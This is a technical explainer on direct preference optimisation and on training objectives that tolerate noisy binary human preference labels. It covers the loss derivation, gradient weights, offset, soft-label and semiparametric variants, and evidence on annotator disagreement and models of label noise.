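# Preference optimisation objectives for noisy binary human feedback in language model alignment

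## What does direct preference optimisation do with a binary preference?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about responses, usually of the form "response A is better than response B". It comes after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Developers use it for qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can define with a checkable rule. Many of the judgements are wrong or nearly random, and researchers have proposed training objectives that allow for this. Most of these objectives modify direct preference optimisation (DPO).

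Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a separate network that scores each response, to the judgements. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on the judgements directly. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Xiao, Wang and colleagues count four models in memory during RLHF training and two during DPO training. DPO did not reduce quality in the first experiments, which used models of up to six billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for the RLHF model.

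Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, call DPO a standard objective for aligning models on a fixed dataset. The Allen Institute for AI uses it to train its open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the pairs in OLMo 3's DPO data and a heuristic ordered another 125,000. The DPO loss is the same whether a person, a model or a rule supplied the label.

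### How people produce preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge has marked as better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they collected a widely used early dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

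The interface also let workers rate the strength of their preference. The researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest available strength and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight, with no ties. The data therefore didn't distinguish between a response that a worker found far better and one that the worker found somewhat better.

More recent datasets have been labelled more thoroughly. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of over 40,000 pairs from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five annotators rate each pair on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". They kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded pairs where those three still differed widely. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. Pairs that scored zero stayed in the released data but were not used to train reward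 models. Standard DPO uses only the direction of such a score, so the strength of the preference is lost here too unless the loss is changed to include it.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, with no second response to compare it with. This kind of data calls for other objectives, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) include in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

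### The objective behind the method

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. Suppose that some function r(x, y) gives the true reward of response y to prompt x. The best model, on this view, earns a high reward without moving far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen copy that normally comes straight out of supervised fine-tuning. When Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for a dataset, they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model, training should maximise

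expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's probability, over responses drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

The penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from the kind of text that people judged. A learned reward model is accurate only on such text, so a language model that drifts far from it can get high scores for poor responses. Without the penalty, the language model can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

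The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference, and a small β lets it move further for the same gain in reward.

### From the objective to the loss

The derivation takes four steps. The first finds the model that maximises the objective. For a single prompt, some rearrangement turns the objective into

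−β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x),

where

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The optimal model therefore weights each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β). If two responses' rewards differ by 1, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-reward response by e¹⁰ (about 22,000) at β = 0.1 and by e² (about 7.4) at β = 0.5.

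This formula is hard to use as it stands, since nobody can add up a sum over every possible response. The second step turns it round, by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward of a response is β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio measures how much more probable the response is under the optimal model than under the reference model.

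The third step brings in the human judge. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, gives the probability p that a judge prefers A to B:

p = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 0.5, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, which means the intractable sum Z(x) doesn't have to be computed.

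In the last step, the model under training, π_θ, takes the place of the unknown π_opt. Write A for the chosen response and B for the rejected one, and define the log-ratio margin as

h = log [π_θ(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log [π_θ(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)].

The scaled margin is z = βh. The model's implied probability for the recorded preference is then σ(z), and maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

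loss = −log σ(z).

z is the log-odds of the recorded preference, which is also the natural parameter of a Bernoulli distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove that β times a log-ratio can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The substitution loses no generality because that term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal model.

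The loss contains no separate KL term. The penalty survives only through β and the reference probabilities inside h, and Raheja and Pochhi point out that it therefore holds at the optimal solution and does not restrain the model on the way there. β now also works as an exchange rate between margins and log-odds. To express a preference probability of 0.73, the model needs z = 1, which takes a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 but only 2 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. (The same exchange rate fixes how random a judge the loss presumes, a reading that matters for the temperature-like parameters.)

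### What the margin leaves out

The margin compares the trained model with the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this correction, the loss could reward a model for preferences it already had before training.

Because of this correction, the loss on a pair can fall substantially while the model still favours the rejected response. Suppose that the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 15 higher than for the chosen one. If training produces a margin of 10, the loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.31, but the trained model still finds the rejected response about 150 times more probable (e⁵). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, analyse such cases and conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. They also acknowledge that the optimum of the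 RLHF objective favours the rejected response in these cases, so the result reflects the influence of a poor reference model at least as much as it reflects DPO. Perfect labels would not fix this. In studies of label noise, a low DPO loss on a pair therefore shows that the model has moved towards the label, but not necessarily that it agrees with it.

### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Training follows the gradient of the loss, and most of the noise-tolerant objectives differ from DPO in exactly this place. For one pair,

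∇loss = −β · σ(−z) · [∇log π_θ(A | x) − ∇log π_θ(B | x)].

In words: each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected response, and does both in proportion to σ(−z). Since β is the same for every pair, σ(−z) alone decides how hard one label pushes compared with another. This is the gradient weight. It equals one minus the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, so it is small when the model already fits the label and close to 1 when the model strongly contradicts it. (An appendix to the original DPO paper prints the weight with the opposite sign inside σ. The main text has it right, and Yang and colleagues give the same form.)

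The weight is not a detail that one could drop. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it, and the language model could degenerate.

In an example with β = 0.1, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 relative to the reference model, making it about 55 times more probable, and lowered that of the rejected response by 6, making it about 400 times less probable. The margin h is 4 − (−6) = 10, so z = βh = 1. The model assigns the recorded preference a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient weight is σ(−1) = 0.27, so the pair still moves the model towards the chosen response, but with about half the weight it had at the start of training, when the trained and reference models were identical and every pair had z = 0 and a weight of 0.5.

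| Scaled margin z | Probability of the recorded preference, σ(z) | Loss | Gradient weight, σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a single label goes on pushing for as long as training lasts.

### The assumption about labels

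Rafailov and colleagues model the true preference distribution with Bradley–Terry and assume that every recorded comparison label is a faithful draw from it.

This requirement allows some labels to go against the better response, because a faithful draw can favour either one. If the true probability p of preferring A is 0.73, then 27 of 100 careful judges will pick B. Suppose all 100 labels enter the training data and the model is at z = 1. The 73 labels for A each push towards A with weight 0.27, and the 27 labels for B each push towards B with weight 0.73. These pushes cancel, so the model stays at the correct probability. The model learns from this kind of disagreement how close the two responses are.

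The assumption can fail in two places, one of which is the choice model. Bradley–Terry implies that all the judgements reflect a single reward scale. Raheja and Pochhi list ways in which people depart from this, including that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that different annotators can want different things.

Noise can also enter when a judgement is recorded, since an annotator may misread a response or click on the wrong button. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) models this step explicitly. A clean label comes from a Bradley–Terry draw, and the reported label is either that clean label or its reverse. Standard DPO fits the reported label as if it were the clean one, so an error in the record becomes, as Cho and colleagues put it, "a direct gradient on the policy".

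If we reverse the label of the worked pair and leave the model unchanged, the margin becomes −10, z becomes −1, and the weight rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The wrong label therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large as the right one did.

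## What does the exponential-family form of the loss show?

DPO treats each label as a biased coin flip. The distribution of a coin flip belongs to a class called exponential families, and the DPO loss can be written in one line in the notation of that class. Many objectives for noisy labels change one term in that line.

A distribution belongs to an exponential family if the probability of an outcome y has the form

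P(y) = b(y) · exp(η · T(y) − A(η)).

T(y) is a numerical feature of the outcome, and b(y) is a fixed weight. The natural parameter η sets how strongly the distribution favours outcomes with a high T. The log-partition function A(η) makes the probabilities add up to one. Its first and second derivatives are the mean and variance of T.

For a coin-flip, or Bernoulli variable, y is either 1 or 0, T(y) is simply y, and the natural parameter is the log-odds z:

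P(y) = exp(z·y − log(1 + e^z)).

Setting y = 1 gives e^z/(1 + e^z), which is σ(z), and setting y = 0 gives 1 − σ(z). The log-partition function is log(1 + e^z), and its derivative is σ(z), the mean of y.

### Two exponential families in one method

This form appears twice in DPO, first in the optimal policy, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The outcome is a whole response, the fixed weight is its reference probability, T is its reward, and the natural parameter is 1/β. Statisticians call this policy an exponential tilting of the reference model. At 1/β = 0 the policy equals the reference model, and as 1/β grows, probability moves towards responses with higher rewards.

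The label is the other exponential family: the coin-flip above, with y = 1 when response A wins.

The margin h links the policy's exponential family to the label's. Tilting the reference policy raises the log-odds of A against B by h, which is the reward difference divided by β. The label's natural parameter, z = βh, is therefore the reward difference. The policy's log-partition function, log Z(x), is intractable, but it cancels from the reward difference. The label's log-partition function sums over only two outcomes, one for each possible winner, so it takes almost no compute.

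### The loss in one line

Let t be the target label, which is 1 for a hard label and lies between 0 and 1 for a soft one. The usual loss for such a target is the cross-entropy,

−t log σ(z) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(z)).

Since log σ(z) = z − log(1 + e^z) and log(1 − σ(z)) = −log(1 + e^z), this simplifies to

L(z) = log(1 + e^z) − t·z.

With t = 1 it is the DPO loss, −log σ(z). The derivative with respect to z is

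σ(z) − t,

the predicted probability minus the target. For t = 1 it equals −σ(−z), which is the gradient weight with a minus sign. The second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is positive at every finite z and does not depend on t. The loss is therefore strictly convex, and if it has a minimum, the minimum lies where σ(z) = t, or z = log[t/(1 − t)].

With a hard label, the loss has no minimum at any finite z, because σ(z) is always below 1. The loss on the pair keeps falling as z grows, roughly like e^(−z). Any target strictly between 0 and 1 gives a minimum at a finite z, but that minimum can still be far from the reference model. A target of 0.9 puts it at z = 2.2. At β = 0.1 that is a margin of 22, which multiplies the reference model's odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. At β = 0.5 the factor is 81.

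Repeated judgements of the same pair can give the loss a finite minimum without any change to the labels. The loss is linear in t, so the average of many hard-label losses on one pair equals a single loss whose target is the average label. If 73 judges choose A and 27 choose B, the gradients therefore cancel at σ(z) = 0.73. When a dataset has only one label per pair, the model has to learn from similar pairs that the preference is uncertain, or training has to stop before z grows too large.

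### Target, scale and offset

One can alter this loss by changing the target t, multiplying z by a scale c, or subtracting an offset δ from it. All of these fit into

L(z) = log(1 + e^u) − t·u, where u = c·z − δ.

The push towards the recorded label is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to z, which equals c·(t − σ(c·z − δ)). The table compares standard DPO with one example of each change.

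| Version | Loss | Push at z = −3 | Push at z = 1 | Push at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^z) − z | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Target 0.9 | log(1 + e^z) − 0.9z | 0.85 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Scale 0.5 | log(1 + e^(z/2)) − z/2 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Offset 1 | log(1 + e^(z−1)) − (z − 1) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Lowering the target subtracts the same amount from the push everywhere, so the push changes sign once the model becomes more confident than the target. Conservative DPO (cDPO) does this with t = 1 − ε. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) builds on robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects the loss for random flips at a rate below one half. In the notation used here, that correction amounts to a target of (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε is above 0.

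Reducing the scale of z makes the gradient weights of different pairs more even. Under DPO, a pair at z = −3 has about 20 times the weight of a pair at z = 3, and halving the scale reduces that ratio to about 4.5. Dividing the reward difference by an annotator temperature changes the scale of z, as does changing β while the margin h stays fixed.

An offset shifts the whole loss curve along the z axis. With a hard label, the pair's loss still has no minimum at any finite z, but z must be larger before the gradient becomes small.

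With any of these changes, the loss still pushes the model towards labels it strongly contradicts. As z falls, the push rises towards 1 for DPO and for the offset, 0.9 for the softened target and 0.5 for the smaller scale. Making the push fade again requires a different loss function, but not every replacement for the logistic loss does this. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) bases its theory on generalised preference optimisation, a common form for losses on preference pairs. Its special cases include DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and a ranking method called SLiC.

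### An offset for strong preferences

The best-known example of an offset is ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* to use the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Its loss is −log σ(z − δ), with a separate δ for each pair.

"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" derives the ODPO loss by assuming random noise in the rewards. Each response's estimated reward receives independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale 1. The difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution. If z is A's estimated reward minus B's, A's noisy reward exceeds B's with probability σ(z), as in the Bradley–Terry model. It exceeds B's by more than δ with probability σ(z − δ). Standard DPO maximises the first probability, and ODPO maximises the second.

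The offset is α · f(score gap), where f is an increasing function and α sets the strength of the effect. In the main experiments, f is the logarithm and α is 1, so the offset is negative when the gap is below 1. At the start of training, when z = 0, a pair with score gap g has a weight of g/(1 + g). The largest possible gap in the experiment on film reviews was 2, so ODPO could raise the starting weight of a clear preference only from DPO's 0.5 to 0.67. It could lower the weight of a near-tie much further, to about 0.05 for a gap of 0.05.

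In that experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They varied β and identified the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence from the reference model. All of these models were trained with ODPO when the dataset had 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% were when it had 7,500. In a test on toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. The gap narrowed at 10,000 pairs.

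The result on summaries, where the scores came from people, was weaker. Amini and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated text is. ODPO won between 48% and 62% of the direct comparisons, and only the 62% result was more than two standard errors from an even split. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of wrong labels. In the sentiment task, the preferred response was always the one the classifier scored higher, so no label was wrong by the standard used for evaluation.

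ODPO needs a score for each response or a rating of the difference, and many datasets have neither. Where ratings exist, they can also be used in the loss as measurements. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) models the rating gap as the true reward difference plus Gaussian noise with variance V. With DPO's implied rewards, this adds (gap − z)²/(2V) to the loss. The loss then has a finite minimum even for a hard label, because beyond some z the squared term rises faster than the preference term falls.

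### DPO and IPO as classification

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *C2-DPO*, starting from machine-learning practice. They treat each pair as a classification problem with two classes, "A wins" and "B wins", to which the model assigns probabilities σ(z) and 1 − σ(z). A method then consists of a target distribution and a loss that measures how far the model's probabilities are from it.

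Hard labels with cross-entropy give DPO, and soft labels with cross-entropy give cDPO. IPO uses a soft label of σ(1/2), about 0.62, with the squared difference between the predicted log-odds z and the target log-odds, (z − 1/2)². Cross-entropy with the same soft label would also have its minimum at z = 1/2, but the two losses differ in how strongly they move the model towards it. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to z grows without limit as z moves away from 1/2, whereas that of cross-entropy never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

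Asadi and colleagues describe the best solutions as those with zero loss. This is true for IPO, but the lowest value of cross-entropy with soft labels is the entropy of the label, which is 0.33 for a target of 0.9. Raw loss values from runs with different targets are therefore not comparable.

Their framework also shows that no choice of target can control the overall level of the two responses' probabilities. Reaching σ(z) = t determines only the ratio between them, relative to the reference model. A margin of 22 can mean that the chosen response gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 20, or that the chosen response lost 30 and the rejected one lost 52. In their DPO runs, Asadi and colleagues saw the sum of the two log-ratios fall steeply. Their remedy, C2-DPO, penalises the square of that sum to discourage solutions in which both probabilities fall.

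### What the loss can learn and what the margin can express

The minimum at σ(z) = t applies to a single pair. A language model has to fit all pairs at once, and its margins are tied together because each is a difference between two scores. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) first examine how good the logistic loss is if the model may assign any log-odds to any pair, and then what changes when the log-odds have to be score differences.

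Without the restriction, the predictor that minimises the loss gives every pair its true log-odds. If a predictor assigns probability q where the true probability is p, its excess loss is the KL divergence between the two Bernoulli distributions, and |p − q| is at most the square root of half that excess. Accuracy is how often the sign of z matches a judge's choice, and its shortfall from the best possible is at most twice |p − q|. Averaged over pairs, the shortfall is at most √2 times the square root of the average excess loss. An excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0001 allows up to 1.4. Wills and colleagues present these as standard results applied to DPO.

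Because the log-odds of each preference equal a difference in scores, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero for any three responses. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, each log-odds is 1, so the log-odds of A over C must be 2, a probability of 0.88. If judges prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the three log-odds sum to 1 and no set of scores fits, even though the majority preferences rank the responses consistently. If they prefer C to A 73% of the time, the preferences form a cycle and the sum is 3.

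Wills and colleagues call the average squared sum the triangle-curl, and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. They bound the excess loss by two terms. The first is the model's error in approximating the best-fitting scores, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which doesn't depend on the network's size. When all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, there is also a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so some of this loss is unavoidable. It can still be small, since a triangle-curl of 1 adds at most about 0.04 to the best achievable loss.

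Random label flips create a triangle-curl even when the clean preferences follow Bradley–Terry. If the clean log-odds are 1, 1 and 2, as above, reversing 10% of the labels makes the observed log-odds 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. The sum around the triangle is then 0.78 + 0.78 − 1.42 = 0.14 instead of zero. With clean log-odds of 3, 3 and 6, the same flip rate gives a sum of 1.49. Flips therefore cause larger departures from Bradley–Terry when the responses differ greatly in quality.

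### When the link is not logistic

The link function turns a reward difference into a preference probability, and Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function σ. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the probability of the recorded preference is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u) for a reward difference u. This curve levels off at ε and 1 − ε instead of 0 and 1, so it is no longer logistic. Careless judges or groups with opposite biases would distort the link in other ways.

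Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tested what such a distortion does to DPO. He simulated preferences between ten possible actions, with a small neural network as the policy, and drew the labels from the link

0.5 · σ(4(u − s)) + 0.5 · σ(4(u + s)).

One can read this as a crowd of judges, half biased towards the first response and half towards the second, where s is the size of the bias. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and a reward difference of 1 produces the right label 98% of the time. At s = 1.5 the same difference produces the right label only 56% of the time, but a difference of 2 does so 94% of the time. The judges therefore label large differences reliably and small ones barely better than chance, which no single logistic curve can reproduce.

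Kallus trained each method on 1,000 pairs, repeated the simulation 1,000 times for values of s from 0 to 1.5, and compared average rewards at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Every method did well with the logistic link, but DPO's reward fell as s grew. Part of any such fall comes from the labels, which carry less information when the link is nearly flat around zero. A method that estimated the link still got higher rewards than DPO under the same conditions, so the wrong link also explains part of the fall.

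His three methods all search for a policy without assuming a link:

- PSPO takes the margins of a candidate policy, fits the best non-decreasing curve from margins to labels, and scores the policy by the likelihood under that curve. In the simulation its performance was nearly flat as s grew, but lower than that of the best method.
- OSPO estimates the curve by smoothing the labels of pairs with similar margins. Small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. It performed best at every value of s.
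- RSPO avoids the curve altogether and ranks pairs against one another. A pair in which the first response won should have a larger margin than a pair in which it lost. The practical version applies a logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' margins, each measured in favour of the chosen response, and its results also worsened as s grew.

When the link is unknown, the labels no longer determine the scale of the margins, because a change in the link can offset any rescaling. Kallus therefore has to set the scale afterwards by choosing how far the policy may diverge from the reference model. OSPO also needs a separate check of the margins against the labels to distinguish a policy from its reverse, which would favour the worst responses. The guarantees assume that the class of models contains the optimal policy exactly.

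The methods are also harder to train. Kallus ran a small test on the language model Qwen3-0.6B, using labels he simulated from a reward model's scores. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic curve, but PSPO and OSPO were unstable, and RSPO was steadier than either. Because the test had only four repetitions, he advises reading the results "qualitatively".

The most restrictive assumption for human data is that the same link holds for every pair. Judges may find some prompts much harder than others, and two pairs with the same reward difference would then have different error rates. Kallus argues that if we know only that the better response wins more than half the time, we can generally learn from the data which response is better, but not by how much.

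## How noisy are human preferences, and what does the noise do to standard DPO?

Two careful people who compare the same pair of responses often choose differently. Papers on noisy preferences commonly quote noise rates of 20–40%, but most of these figures measure disagreement between judges, some of which are models. Measuring the true error rate would require a set of correct answers, and *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that none exists. It therefore rates each method by the quality of the models trained on the cleaned data.

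### How often judges agree

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to two early measurements cited in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

Converting an agreement rate into an error rate requires assumptions about how the judges err. If every pair has one right answer and two judges each miss it independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies an error rate of about 16%. For Anthropic's 63%, the same formula gives about 25%, but if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time.

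Ties further complicate the comparison. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators could choose either response or call the two equal. The label from the first three annotators matched the fourth annotator's on 62.7% of 500 instances and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 60.5%. In *RRHF* (2023), reviewers labelled 30 shared pairs of dialogue responses. On average, two reviewers gave the same label 57.7% of the time but contradicted each other only 15.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, presumably, one reviewer chose a response and the other called a tie.

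Newer datasets keep several votes per pair. MultiPref is one of the few public ones that also identify the annotators, and *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses it to study annotator bias. It contains 41,844 judgements from 227 annotators, four for each of 10,461 comparisons. About a quarter of the judgements were ties, and Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 left after removing them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of comparisons received split votes in MultiPref, PersonalLLM, and NVIDIA's multi-annotator datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The released HelpSteer3 ratings probably understate annotator disagreement, because NVIDIA's team had already filtered out the most discordant ones.

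A few votes give little information about any single pair. If 73% of all possible judges prefer A, four judges drawn at random will vote 4–0 for A in 28% of cases, vote 3–1 for A in 42%, split evenly in 23%, and choose B by a majority in 6%. Judges can therefore split without any of them making a mistake, or vote unanimously when other judges would disagree.

Much of the disagreement looks like taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies by hand the causes of disagreement in 100 randomly chosen examples of split preferences from each of two datasets. People differed over how long an answer should be and how it should be organised, over creative requests with no correct answer, over whether the model should have refused, and over which of two refusals was better. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines the true probability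 that response A is preferred to response B as the share of the population that prefers A. By that definition a 60–40 split contains no errors, whereas treating the majority's choice as the truth would count 40% of the same labels as noise.

Some pairs are defective. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports that HH-RLHF, the public release of the crowdworker comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, includes pairs with two identical responses and pairs with one empty response.

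### The sources of the 20–40% and 25% figures

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compiled the 20–40% range from earlier studies. They call a label noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as expert preferences. Only one of their ten entries concerns human labels, with a noise rate of 19–37% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. The other nine are for AI judges and reward models, with rates from 15% to about 41%. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeat the range as the level of noise that recent studies observed "whether the annotators are humans or LLMs", though the evidence for humans comes largely from one study of one benchmark.

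*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) claims that more than 25% of HH-RLHF is noise, citing Wang and colleagues and a later paper. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different random order, and averaged the ten reward differences for every pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average favoured the response that the crowdworker had rejected, so the figure measures how often the models, on average, disagreed with the labels they were trained on.

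Even a perfect reward model would contradict many honest labels. If judges pick the better response 75% of the time on average, as faithful Bradley–Terry judges might when most pairs are close, a perfect model disagrees with 25% of the labels. Wang and colleagues offer evidence that this honest variation doesn't explain all of the contradicted labels. They sorted the validation pairs by average reward difference, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label for 95.6% of the group with the highest differences, 54.4% of pairs with differences near zero and 16.4% of the group with the lowest. Reversing the labels of the lowest-ranked 20% of training pairs also improved the reward models trained on them. However, GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set, so both checks depend on its judgement, and it may share preferences with the reward models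 that the crowdworkers did not share.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the same dataset is noisy (125,334 of 321,600 items), well above the earlier estimate of 25%. The training set has about 161,000 pairs, so the items may be single responses. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither is a safe value to use as the flip rate in a loss function.

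### Four models of label noise

Let Δ be the true reward difference between responses A and B, let p = σ(Δ) be the probability that a faithful Bradley–Terry judge prefers A, and let q be the probability that the recorded label is A.

**Random flips.** Every label has the same probability ε of being reversed:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This noise model describes misclicks, record mix-ups and annotators who sometimes answer without reading. Some studies start from labels that are always correct, so p = 1 and q = 1 − ε for every pair.

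**Annotator temperature.** The judge's choices become more random as ω grows:

q = σ(Δ/ω).

At ω = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. (How ω relates to β is a matter for the temperature-like parameters.)

**Pair-dependent flips.** The flip rate becomes a function of the prompt and the two responses:

q = ε(x, A, B) + (1 − 2ε(x, A, B)) · p.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that preference data usually has noise of this kind, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The function is unknown and hard to separate from p when each pair has only one label. Gao and colleagues use a special case to imitate a reward model's mistakes. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each response's reward and label the response with the higher total as preferred. The wrong response then wins with probability Φ(−|Δ|/(s√2)),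 where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so errors become rarer as the gap between the two rewards grows.

**Systematic evaluator bias.** Let a be 1 if a response has some attribute, such as Markdown formatting, and 0 otherwise. Annotator k gives the attribute a bonus θₖ that has nothing to do with quality:

qₖ = σ(Δ + θₖ(a_A − a_B)).

The bias has no effect when both responses have the attribute or both lack it.

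The table gives the probability that the recorded label names the better response under a faithful judge and under three of these models.

| Reward difference | Faithful judge | Random flips, ε = 0.2 | Temperature, ω = 2 | Bias of 2 towards the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
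| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Random flips and temperature are almost indistinguishable up to a reward difference of 2. Beyond that, random flips cap the probability of choosing the better response at 1 − ε = 0.80, even when one response is a good answer and the other is gibberish, whereas a judge with a high temperature still gets the obvious pairs right.

The two models also distort the rewards differently. Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair by ω, which preserves the ratios between reward differences. Under random flips, the log-odds cannot exceed log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Reward differences of 2 and 8 then produce log-odds of 0.99 and 1.39, so most of the distinction between a good answer and an excellent one is lost.

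The GPT-4 check by Wang and colleagues can't show which model fits real annotators better. They ordered pairs by how much higher the reward models scored the recorded choice than the other response, so a reversed label on an obvious pair lands in the bottom group, and the top group looks clean under either model. Telling the models apart would require counting the obvious pairs in the bottom group. Wang and colleagues print one, a question about studying for tests, with an average reward difference of −5.86. If that difference is accurate, a Bradley–Terry judge with ω = 1 would make the recorded choice about three times in 1,000, so a slip is a likelier explanation. However, a dataset of this size would contain a few such cases even without slips.

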